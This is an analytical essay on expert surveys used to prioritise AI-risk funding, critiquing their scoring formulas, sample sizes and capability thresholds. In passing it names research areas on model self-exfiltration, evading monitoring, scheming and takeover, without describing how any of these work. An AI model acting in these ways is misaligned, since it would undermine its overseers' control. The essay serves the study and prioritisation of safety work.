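The result depends heavily on whether the later help arrives. Suppose there is an even chance that it never does, and that without it the same grant would remove 10 units from the late risk. Early work on the late risk is then worth 5.5 units on average (half of 1 plus half of 10), so the order reverses if work on the early risk is still worth 4. Two experts could therefore agree about how bad a risk is and still disagree about funding work on it, because only one of them trusts future AI to deal with it.

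Greg Colbourn, who wants a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence, argued in the online discussion of the paper that nobody has shown that aligning superintelligence is possible even in principle. He put the risk of takeover at about 90 percent. He thought the other problems hardly matter, since most of them arise only if humans are still in charge. His objection applies to Cotton-Barratt as well. If no amount of work can make superintelligence safe, the safety tax never comes down, and the last column should have the highest score for misalignment.

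Moorhouse answered that a risk doesn't deserve the whole budget just because it would ruin everything, since likelihood and tractability matter too. He compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 percent with someone who puts it at 1 percent. If work against takeover and other work are equally tractable and neglected, the first person will value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does, but will still value other work about 0.4 times as highly. The first person should then value work against takeover only one and a half times as highly as other work, and someone at 90 percent should value it nine times as highly.

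Colbourn replied that even this was too generous, because he thinks the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, which would make most of the other work unnecessary. That follows if he is right about alignment, and Moorhouse agreed that preparing for other problems looks less important to anyone who thinks takeover is very likely. Their main disagreement is about how likely alignment is to work. A matrix containing only importance scores would hide this, so it would help to ask experts for that probability separately.

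### The Kilian survey of 2022

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) asked people to rate both capability levels and kinds of risk, to gather material for building scenarios of the future. The survey covered 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and who develops advanced AI, with three or four possible conditions for each and 47 in all. The paper appeared in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

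The researchers approached AI companies, university groups and analysts of emerging technology, and recruited on forums and at conferences about existential risk. They received 79 surveys on how likely the conditions were and only 42 on their impact, which many people found harder to judge. Respondents rated their own expertise as basic, intermediate or expert, and those with basic knowledge gave much more scattered ratings.

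For likelihood, respondents chose from five verbal answers. The survey form, *Instructions*, attached a range to each one, from 5 to 20 percent for "very unlikely" up to 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". For impact, an early worksheet called *AI Alternative Futures* offered five answers from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease", with "no effect" in the middle, to describe what a condition would do to security. The paper reports averages between 0 and 1, and a higher impact score means a worse outcome. These are the results for capability and for the type of risk that dominates:

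| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability: little beyond the systems of 2022 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Moderate capability: increasingly general systems | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| AI ecology: many interacting systems, up to superhuman in several domains | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| AGI: human-level in all domains and able to improve itself | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Misuse as the dominant risk | 0.71 | 0.62 |
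| Failures, including misaligned goals, as the dominant risk | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Structural risk as the dominant risk | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Structural risk here means that AI gradually changes how society works and makes conflict harder to predict. Respondents rated misuse highest for impact and failures highest for likelihood, but the difference in impact is only 0.03, and there were 42 respondents. The descriptions they rated also differed in more than the kind of risk, since the one for misuse assumed that alignment was under control. Respondents were therefore rating a whole future rather than misuse alone.

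The impact scores give some support to the idea that human-level AI would be more dangerous than weaker systems. They can't test Cotton-Barratt's peak, because the survey's top level combines human-level AI with its later growth into superintelligence. Impact also doesn't rise steadily with capability, since the ecology of many AI systems scores below even low capability. If the five answers were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, 0.5 would mean no effect, and the ecology's score would mean that respondents on average expected it to make the world somewhat more secure.

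A funder couldn't use the likelihoods as probabilities in a calculation. Respondents gave 0.42 to high-level AI arriving within 20 years, 0.66 to its arriving in 20 to 40 years and 0.43 to its taking more than 40. The periods are mutually exclusive except for a few years where their definitions overlap, yet the scores add up to 1.51. Kilian and colleagues had told people to rate each condition independently, and the form included a statement that the project was not about prediction.

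To combine conditions, Kilian and colleagues averaged their scores. AGI has an impact of 0.74 and a competitive race to develop it has 0.50, so the pair gets 0.62. Applying the same method to capability levels and risks produces something that looks very much like a finished risk-by-stage matrix:

| Impact, by averaging | Low | Moderate | AI ecology | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.560 | 0.590 | 0.515 | 0.725 |
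| Failures | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.500 | 0.710 |
| Structural risk | 0.495 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.660 |

The averaging guarantees that misuse scores exactly 0.015 above failures in every column and that every risk is worst at AGI. No respondent rated how bad misuse would be at one level of capability compared with another, so the twelve cells contain no more information than the seven scores used to calculate them. The matrix could never show misuse mattering most today and misalignment later, which is the kind of pattern a funder would mainly want to see in it.

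The survey is best read as a record of opinion in 2022, when respondents thought high-level AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. Its lowest capability level, little progress beyond the systems of that year, is no longer possible, because AI models have since begun to resolve open problems in mathematics, as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

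### Telling which column the world is in

Cotton-Barratt gave no threshold for mild superintelligence, so even a funder who agreed with everything he wrote would still need a way to tell when it had begun. He also acknowledged that capability isn't really a single quantity. A system may be far better than any person at mathematics but worse than most people at running a shop.

AI companies now have a practical reason to look for such thresholds. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could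 loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The boundary of a matrix column defined this way would move with human ability instead of staying at a fixed level of AI.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had offered a yardstick eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, a phase called pretraining. They can then test it on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first fragment that actually came next, p₂ to the second and so on, its loss over N fragments is

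L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L when the logarithms are natural ones. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

OpenAI runs the test on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began resolving open mathematical problems at around 0.76. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small drop came with an enormous change in what the models could do, so nobody could have predicted the dangers of a new stage from the loss alone, without observing what models can do at each value.

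Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining only. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code, and loss doesn't register any of that. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

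| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 is even harder to assign to a stage. It has the lowest loss of the four models, which would put it in the most advanced stage, but o3 and o1 both score higher on the index. Moving a stage boundary wouldn't fix this, because the two measures rank the models differently.

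Kaplan had other complaints. Developers can shift the loss figure by changing how they train a model or set up the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

These are good reasons not to use loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said there that perplexity was at least much better than counting computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount.

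According to oaoage, Kaplan would track several things, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is probably the most useful for locating Cotton-Barratt's peak, because his argument depends on AI accelerating capability research more than safety research. Someone would have to measure both effects. The ability to evade monitoring is relevant to misalignment but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model would be in a criminal's hands. Using several measures would therefore bring back the problem with AI companies' separate capability levels, since the world could be in different columns for different risks.

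### The missing grid

No published table has been found that gives an expert's score for each risk at each capability stage. One may exist, perhaps inside a funding organisation. The grid from the Kilian survey looks most similar, but its cells are averages of answers to other questions.

The newest large set of expert scores doesn't fill the gap. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks under two scenarios, both over the next five years, and had no columns for capability. A fixed period mixes the stages together. One expert may expect superintelligence within those years and another may expect systems much like today's, so their scores for cyberattacks, say, could differ even if they agreed about how dangerous each stage would be. The dates people expect also affect which work they want funded. To fill a capability column, researchers would have to describe the stage, ask experts to score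 the risks as if it had arrived, and ask separately when they expected it to arrive.

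## Experts scoring areas of work: the 2025 IAPS survey and the 2026 AI security agenda

Funders pay for work to reduce risks, but there may be serious risks that nobody knows how to reduce. Saeri and colleagues ranked 24 risks by how dangerous experts thought they were, and acknowledged that this was not a cost-benefit analysis because they hadn't asked how feasible or effective countermeasures would be. Two other studies had experts score areas of work instead, though neither included a column for development stages.

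### The questions in the IAPS survey

Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveyed researchers about technical work on AI safety and security. O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 people, mainly people who had written key publications in those areas. The 53 who took part picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well.

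The experts rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would greatly lower the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment" of about $10 million over two years would bring substantial progress, of a kind people could measure, on the area's underlying problems.

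The threshold for severe harm is low compared with human extinction, so research that would prevent accidents killing 200 people could score a 5, the same as research that would prevent extinction. The budget is realistic for a single grant programme, but spending $10 million on every area would cost $1.05 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to give to all AI work in 2026.

The experts made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area and about ten per expert. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. The dropped areas included auditing, methods for limiting concentration of power, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Cotton-Barratt's argument about where the danger peaks depends on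 that last ability. These areas have no score because too few of their specialists answered, not because anyone judged them unimportant.

### The promise score

To rank the remaining 76 areas, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The maximum is 25. Multiplying favours areas that do fairly well on both questions over areas that do very well on one. A 4 and a 4 make 16, while a 5 and a 3 make 15. It also treats degrees of agreement as if they were amounts, which Stevens's rules for ordinal scales don't allow. These were the ten highest scores, with the number of ratings in brackets:

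| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
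| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing groups of interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of interacting agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced abilities | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

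O'Brien and colleagues saw a preference for practical testing and monitoring over theory. The ranking supports this, since mathematical research on how neural networks learn took the last three places. The exact order at the top is much less meaningful because a single answer could change it. Three experts rated the importance of weapons testing, and their whole-number ratings averaged 4.67, so they must have given two 5s and a 4. If the third expert had also answered 5, weapons testing would have scored 21.67 and come first.

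The published list of the 15 most promising areas also doesn't match its stated selection rule. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions. Exactly 15 areas meet that condition, but the list contains the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. It includes two areas with tractability below 4, one at 3.50, and leaves out two that qualify: communication and transparency among interacting agents, and aligning AI with the values of different groups.

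Agreement among the experts varied widely. O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean), averaged across the two questions. The work on hidden abilities had the lowest variance, 0.29, and the most ratings, so its high score is one of the best supported in the survey. The variance for oversight of agents was 0.47.

Research on AI designs that allow mathematical proofs of safety was at the other extreme, with a variance of 2.80. Twelve experts rated its importance 3.92 on average, but the variance implies that seven or eight of them answered 5 and three or four answered 1 or 2. A funder who saw only the average could mistake it for mild approval and miss that the experts were split over whether the work matters at all.

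O'Brien and colleagues also highlighted that 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable, which they took as a strong signal for funders. The signal is weaker than they suggested, because each expert rated about ten areas within their own specialities, and it would be odd if many had found nothing worth funding. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. They suggested asking future respondents to report their areas of expertise so that the analysis could take it into account.

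They also described the leading areas as underfunded relative to the risk, but the survey had no question about current funding. The word "additional" in the tractability statement may have prompted experts to consider current funding, but their answers don't show how much they believed there was. The promise score therefore combines importance and tractability but has no separate measure of neglectedness.

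### Important areas that $10 million might not move

The survey's eight important but "not tractable" areas appear to be those whose importance exceeded their tractability by at least a full point:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Protecting the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
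| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that protects data while in use) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
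| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |

"Not tractable" is a harsh description of these scores. The neutral answer is 3, and in only two of the eight areas experts leaned towards disagreeing that $10 million would help. They leaned towards agreeing in four, and one of those, understanding how language models reason, is also on the list of the 15 most promising areas.

Multiplying the scores changes the rank of some areas considerably. Controlling access ties for third on importance but falls to 44th on promise. Experts on average agreed that preventing a model from copying itself out was important, yet it ranks two places lower on promise than work on incentives between AI agents, whose importance averaged a neutral 3.00. This order might suit a funder with $10 million but not one with $200 million.

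O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger programmes over two to five years, mostly for the security areas. That is plausible for work that involves building hardware or rebuilding company systems. But a low tractability score at $10 million could mean either that a problem is expensive to solve or that nobody knows how to solve it. Repeating the question with a budget of, say, $100 million over five years would help to distinguish the two.

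### What stages would have added

Lifecycle columns would probably have added little to this survey, because the descriptions of many areas already include a lifecycle stage. For example, altering a model's pretraining is part of training, while responding to security incidents happens after training.

The survey would have been more useful to funders if experts had scored each area separately for different levels of AI capability. The importance statement didn't specify a date or level of capability, so experts had to choose which systems to think about. One area was debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges the arguments, to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. Debate scored 4.10 for importance, but an expert could reasonably think it unimportant for today's systems and essential for superhuman ones.

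The tractability statement covered the next two years, so the promise score multiplies a rating of benefits that could come at any stage by a rating of near-term progress. Separate importance scores for each stage would have shown funders which areas need early work for a distant benefit. They would also have stayed useful for longer as models changed. O'Brien and colleagues noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised new security and reliability problems since the survey closed.

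### The AI security agenda

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covered a narrower subject, the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, but included government policy as well as technical work. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, led the project with RAND. They began by interviewing five of the 30 experts they had invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects.

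Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 68. The participants separately scored the importance of these projects from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups. Seven other experts later joined individual video calls to rate how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing efforts and counted only those large enough to make substantial progress, which excluded student projects and hackathon demonstrations.

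The study thus had separate measures of importance, difficulty and neglect, where the IAPS survey had only importance and tractability. Gekker and colleagues combined them in this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project that a funder might support. The formula divides the value equally among all the efforts, so the new project gets the full value if there are no existing efforts, half if there is one, and a tenth if there are nine. "Effort" covers organisational complexity, coordination and difficulty as well as money, so a score of 2 doesn't mean two units of benefit per dollar.

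Equal sharing is a simple way to account for crowding, and Gekker and colleagues used it because, they said, they had no information about how much each existing effort could contribute. But it gives the average share per effort, while a funder needs to know how much one more effort would add. A tenth team may add almost nothing if nine competent teams are about to solve a problem, but it could be worth more than the other nine combined if they are failing for lack of a good idea and it has one. In projects such as sharing information about attacks, another participant may also make the existing ones more useful.

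### What happened to the importance scores

Gekker and colleagues converted the 1-to-5 scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the verbal descriptions that participants had read in the scoring guide. This is a reasonable way to handle unequal steps between scores, and it makes explicit a judgement about the size of those steps that ordinary averaging hides. It also gives the people who answer 5 most of the influence over the average.

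In an invented example, ten experts all give one project a 4, and give another two 5s and eight 3s. The first project has the higher average on the original scale (4.0 against 3.4), but the second has the higher average after conversion (20.8 against 10). The method therefore favours projects that a minority thinks are crucial over those that everyone thinks are good. Even the project rated most important on the final list, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, scored 46.89, which is possible only if between 41 and 52 percent of its raters gave it a 5.

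The conversion also explains why a shared hub of security documents and training materials ranked first on cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75. The published average and spread imply that 12 people scored it and exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have dropped to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

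Converting the scores also made disagreement hard to report, because the gap between a 4 and a 5 takes up about 82 percent of the converted scale. Gekker and colleagues therefore calculated standard deviations from the original answers and showed them as shades of red in their rankings. Participants agreed closely about confidential computing, with a standard deviation of 0.52, and much less about the deterrence strategy, with 1.12.

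### Why the two rankings differ

These are the top ten projects by each measure, before Gekker and colleagues merged three projects on information sharing. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Rank | By importance | By cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy (46.89) | Hub of security resources (2.29) |
| 2 | Sharing intelligence on threats with AI companies (46.75) | Assessment and auditing (1.74) |
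| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Specifications for red-teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Advice on responding to incidents (1.00) |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships (38.50) | Studying AI as an attacker (0.65) |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information (37.89) | Protocols for reporting incidents (0.59) |
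| 8 | Assessment and auditing (36.83) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.54) | Linking AI's abilities to effects on society (0.53) |
| 10 | Provable limits on AI's actions (35.20) | Standard vocabulary (0.51) |

Only assessment and auditing appears on both the list of cost-effective projects and the list of most important ones. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the lists differ because the cost-effective projects provide basic tools that the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

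Difficulty and crowding strongly influenced the second ranking. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one. The denominator is about 4 for the resource hub, 260 for the deterrence strategy and at least 1,700 for confidential computing. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five and the denominator by a factor of more than 400. Ranking these projects by the denominator alone, lowest first, would produce nine of the same top ten.

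Gekker and colleagues reported that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three measures, so most of the difference must come from the effort ratings. A funder who used the cost-effectiveness list would mostly be relying on seven people's estimates of difficulty. Using those estimates may be better than ignoring difficulty, but they deserve at least as much scrutiny as the importance scores.

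The final published lists differ slightly from the table. Besides merging the information-sharing projects, Gekker and colleagues left auditing off the cost-effectiveness list, although it had the second-highest score, and added background checks for AI company staff, which had ranked eleventh. They explained the merger and the replacement, but not why auditing lost its place on one list while risk management for AI agents kept its place and information sharing appeared on both. Irregular still gave assessment protocols as an example of highly cost-effective work.

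The results for auditing also show how much a ranking depends on who answers. Auditing did better across the two measures than any other project in the security agenda, but it got too few ratings in the IAPS survey to receive a score. The results for confidential computing are more reassuring, since both studies found it important and hard to advance. The two groups of experts used different definitions, so their agreement is useful evidence.

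### Who stood to gain

Three of the 12 authors, Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluation, security assessment and auditing. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that several recommendations, including those on red-teaming specifications, auditing, security standards and public-private partnerships, could enlarge Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a startup whose monitoring tools for AI agents match the recommendations on managing and restricting agents.

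RAND handled some authors' conflicts of interest through its peer review process. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before starting. RAND asked them whether anything in the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour those authors, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

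This is a serious safeguard, and more than most surveys of this kind offer. Reviewers can catch a biased formula or an inflated conclusion, but they are less able to correct earlier choices, such as which experts the organisers invited through their professional networks or the wording of the projects those experts scored. High scores for auditing and red-teaming don't show that anything went wrong, because people may have founded a company in this field because they thought the work was needed. Leaving auditing off the cost-effectiveness list, if anything, worked against Irregular's interest. A funder who wanted more assurance could ask a group with no links to these companies to rescore the projects, starting with red-teaming, on which participants disagreed more than on most.

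### Stages in the security agenda

The description of the project on AI as an attacker already included a capability stage, saying that "at higher capabilities" a model might attack the computers it runs on. Participants could score how much this matters now or how much it would matter once such models exist, and the importance score of 29.13 doesn't show which they did. Separate columns for the two stages would have distinguished these answers. They would also have helped with long projects such as tamper-proof hardware, which someone may have to start building a stage before anyone needs it.

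The effort a project requires can also change as AI becomes more capable. If AI takes over much of the programming, a project to produce more secure code could become both easier and more urgent. A full column for each stage would therefore need new estimates of importance, effort and existing work, and the cost-effectiveness ranking could change completely between stages.

### How the questions multiply

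Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to filling a grid in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures for reducing risk, with a separate rating for each measure against each of four risks. Separate ratings are useful to a funder because a measure that works well against one risk may do nothing about another, and a single score would hide that difference.

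It also meant 108 ratings for anyone who completed the whole grid. The survey drew a complaint that it was "long and demanding", and 29 people started it without finishing. If they were busier or less interested in the subject than those who finished, the survey's length also affected whose opinions it recorded.

There was still no column for stages. One comment suggested that curating training data might suit near-term models better than later ones. With a stage column, the expert could have expressed that as two different ratings. Three capability stages would have raised the total from 108 to 324, because the number of ratings needed to answer one question about every cell is

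ratings = areas of work × risks × stages

Each expert in the IAPS survey scored only some of its 105 areas, which gave an average of 5.2 assessments per area. Dividing each area into three development stages would create 315 cells, and the survey's 546 assessments would average 1.7 per cell, below its own minimum of three. Keeping the average at 5.2 would take about 159 experts working at the same rate, and O'Brien and colleagues had needed 515 invitations to get 53. Dividing the cells again by three risks would produce 945.

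For the security agenda, each effort-scoring call lasted about an hour and covered up to 68 projects, so experts already had as little as 53 seconds per project, before subtracting time for the introduction. Scoring each project separately for three development stages in the same time would leave less than 18 seconds per score.

Health researchers avoid part of this trade-off with the CHNRI method, described in *Ideometrics*. Dozens of experts propose research ideas, the organisers merge similar ones, and all the experts score every idea on a small set of criteria. Because the same people judge everything, an area can't do well merely because its own supporters chose to score it. But the workload grows with every idea and criterion, so the method suits a short list better than a grid of hundreds of cells.

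A funder could shorten the list first and ask about stages only for the areas that remain. Fifteen areas at three stages would require 45 importance ratings, few enough for one person to do carefully. When shortening the list, experts would need to judge each area's greatest importance at any stage. If they judged only present importance, they would discard areas that matter little today but a great deal later.

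## Experts scoring risks: the MIT Delphi study of 272 experts

A funder choosing between areas of work also needs to know how bad the underlying dangers are. Saeri and colleagues tried to measure this in a Delphi study between September and November 2025, asking experts to estimate the probability of harm from 24 AI risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The study's definition of a catastrophe includes large financial losses as well as mass death.

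### Who answered

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. The researchers emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and published a form for volunteers. They could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

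More than two-thirds of the experts worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked for companies building the most advanced AI. About 79 percent were in North America or Europe.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which averaged eight of the 24. As many as 163 people could rate the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 could rate environmental harm. Because different groups rated different risks, a gap between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them. Comparing the answers of people who rated both risks would help to check this.

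Experts could revise their ratings in the second and third rounds, and 214 of the 272 completed all three. To save effort, the researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged without considering the objections to it, so an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the expert found those objections unconvincing.

### From 100 points to a probability

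To measure severity, MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the study, asked experts how likely a given risk was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 points among the levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no measures against AI risks beyond their existing ones. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

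To get a mean severity, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each number by its probability:

mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. The mean severity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.75 = 3.15, and the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent. The published probability for each risk is the average number of points its raters gave to "catastrophic".

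A probability of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the experts predicted a catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, on the project's own website, could lead readers to make this mistake because it describes the bars on one chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic".

Very different dangers can also have the same mean severity. An expert who is certain of substantial harm and one who sees an even chance of negligible harm and catastrophe both give a mean of 3. A funder trying to prevent the worst outcomes should look at the probability of catastrophe instead.

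### The main results

The first five rows of this table list, in order, the risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, and misalignment is not among them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | about 22% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
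| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| False information | 13% | between 5% and 10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. "False information" covers errors that AI systems unintentionally produce or spread, while deliberate disinformation has its own row.

The highest mean severities are almost equal: 3.49 for competition and for weapons and cyberattacks, 3.47 for concentration of power, and 3.44 for false information. The probabilities of catastrophe differ much more. Misalignment is not among the top five risks by mean severity, but its probability of catastrophe is about four percentage points higher than that of false information. Which risk a funder would put first therefore depends on the measure used.

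With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 percent. Concentration of power was at 11 percent, as was inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent. The environmental harm figure is based on the study's smallest group of raters.

The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings are not enough to show that a funder should aim its grants at companies and governments, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. For example, a company could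 be largely responsible for a risk but ignore all the work a grant funds.

### How far the experts disagreed

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. They disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no record of past catastrophes to guide an estimate.

The published intervals give a rough idea of the spread. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average of 21.0 percent has a 95 percent interval from 15.1 to 27.5, which shows how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts. If all 84 people who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

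(27.5 − 15.1) / (2 × 1.96) × √84 ≈ 29 percentage points

A standard deviation of 29 points around an average of 21 is very wide, because nobody can answer below zero. If three-quarters of the experts had said 5 percent and a quarter had said 69 percent, the average would be 21 and the standard deviation about 28. The real answers were surely more varied, but many must have been well below the average and some far above it. A funder who takes 21 percent as the typical expert's view probably overestimates it.

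The same calculation gives about 29 points for concentration of power and about 20 each for competition and false information. The differences between the leading risks are small compared with the differences between experts.

The experts also disagreed about what worried them most. Only 26.8 percent put the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three concerns. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent of them.

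Agreement looks stronger in the ratings of vulnerability, particularly at the extremes. When the median rating was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), experts met the study's standard for consensus 81 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when it was 3. Part of this gap comes from the standard, which requires at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it. (Saeri and colleagues put that majority at more than 60 percent in one place and more than 50 percent in another.) Because 5 is the top of the scale, a median of 5 means that at least half the experts answered 5, which nearly meets the majority condition already, whereas the median can be 3 even if far fewer than half answered 3.

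### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including death and injury, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. Physical harm counts as catastrophic above a million deaths, and financial loss counts as catastrophic at $100 billion.

These thresholds are far apart on any ordinary valuation of life. At an illustrative $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The scale therefore rates a $100 billion loss as catastrophic and 900,000 deaths as only severe, though the deaths are 90 times as bad by this valuation.

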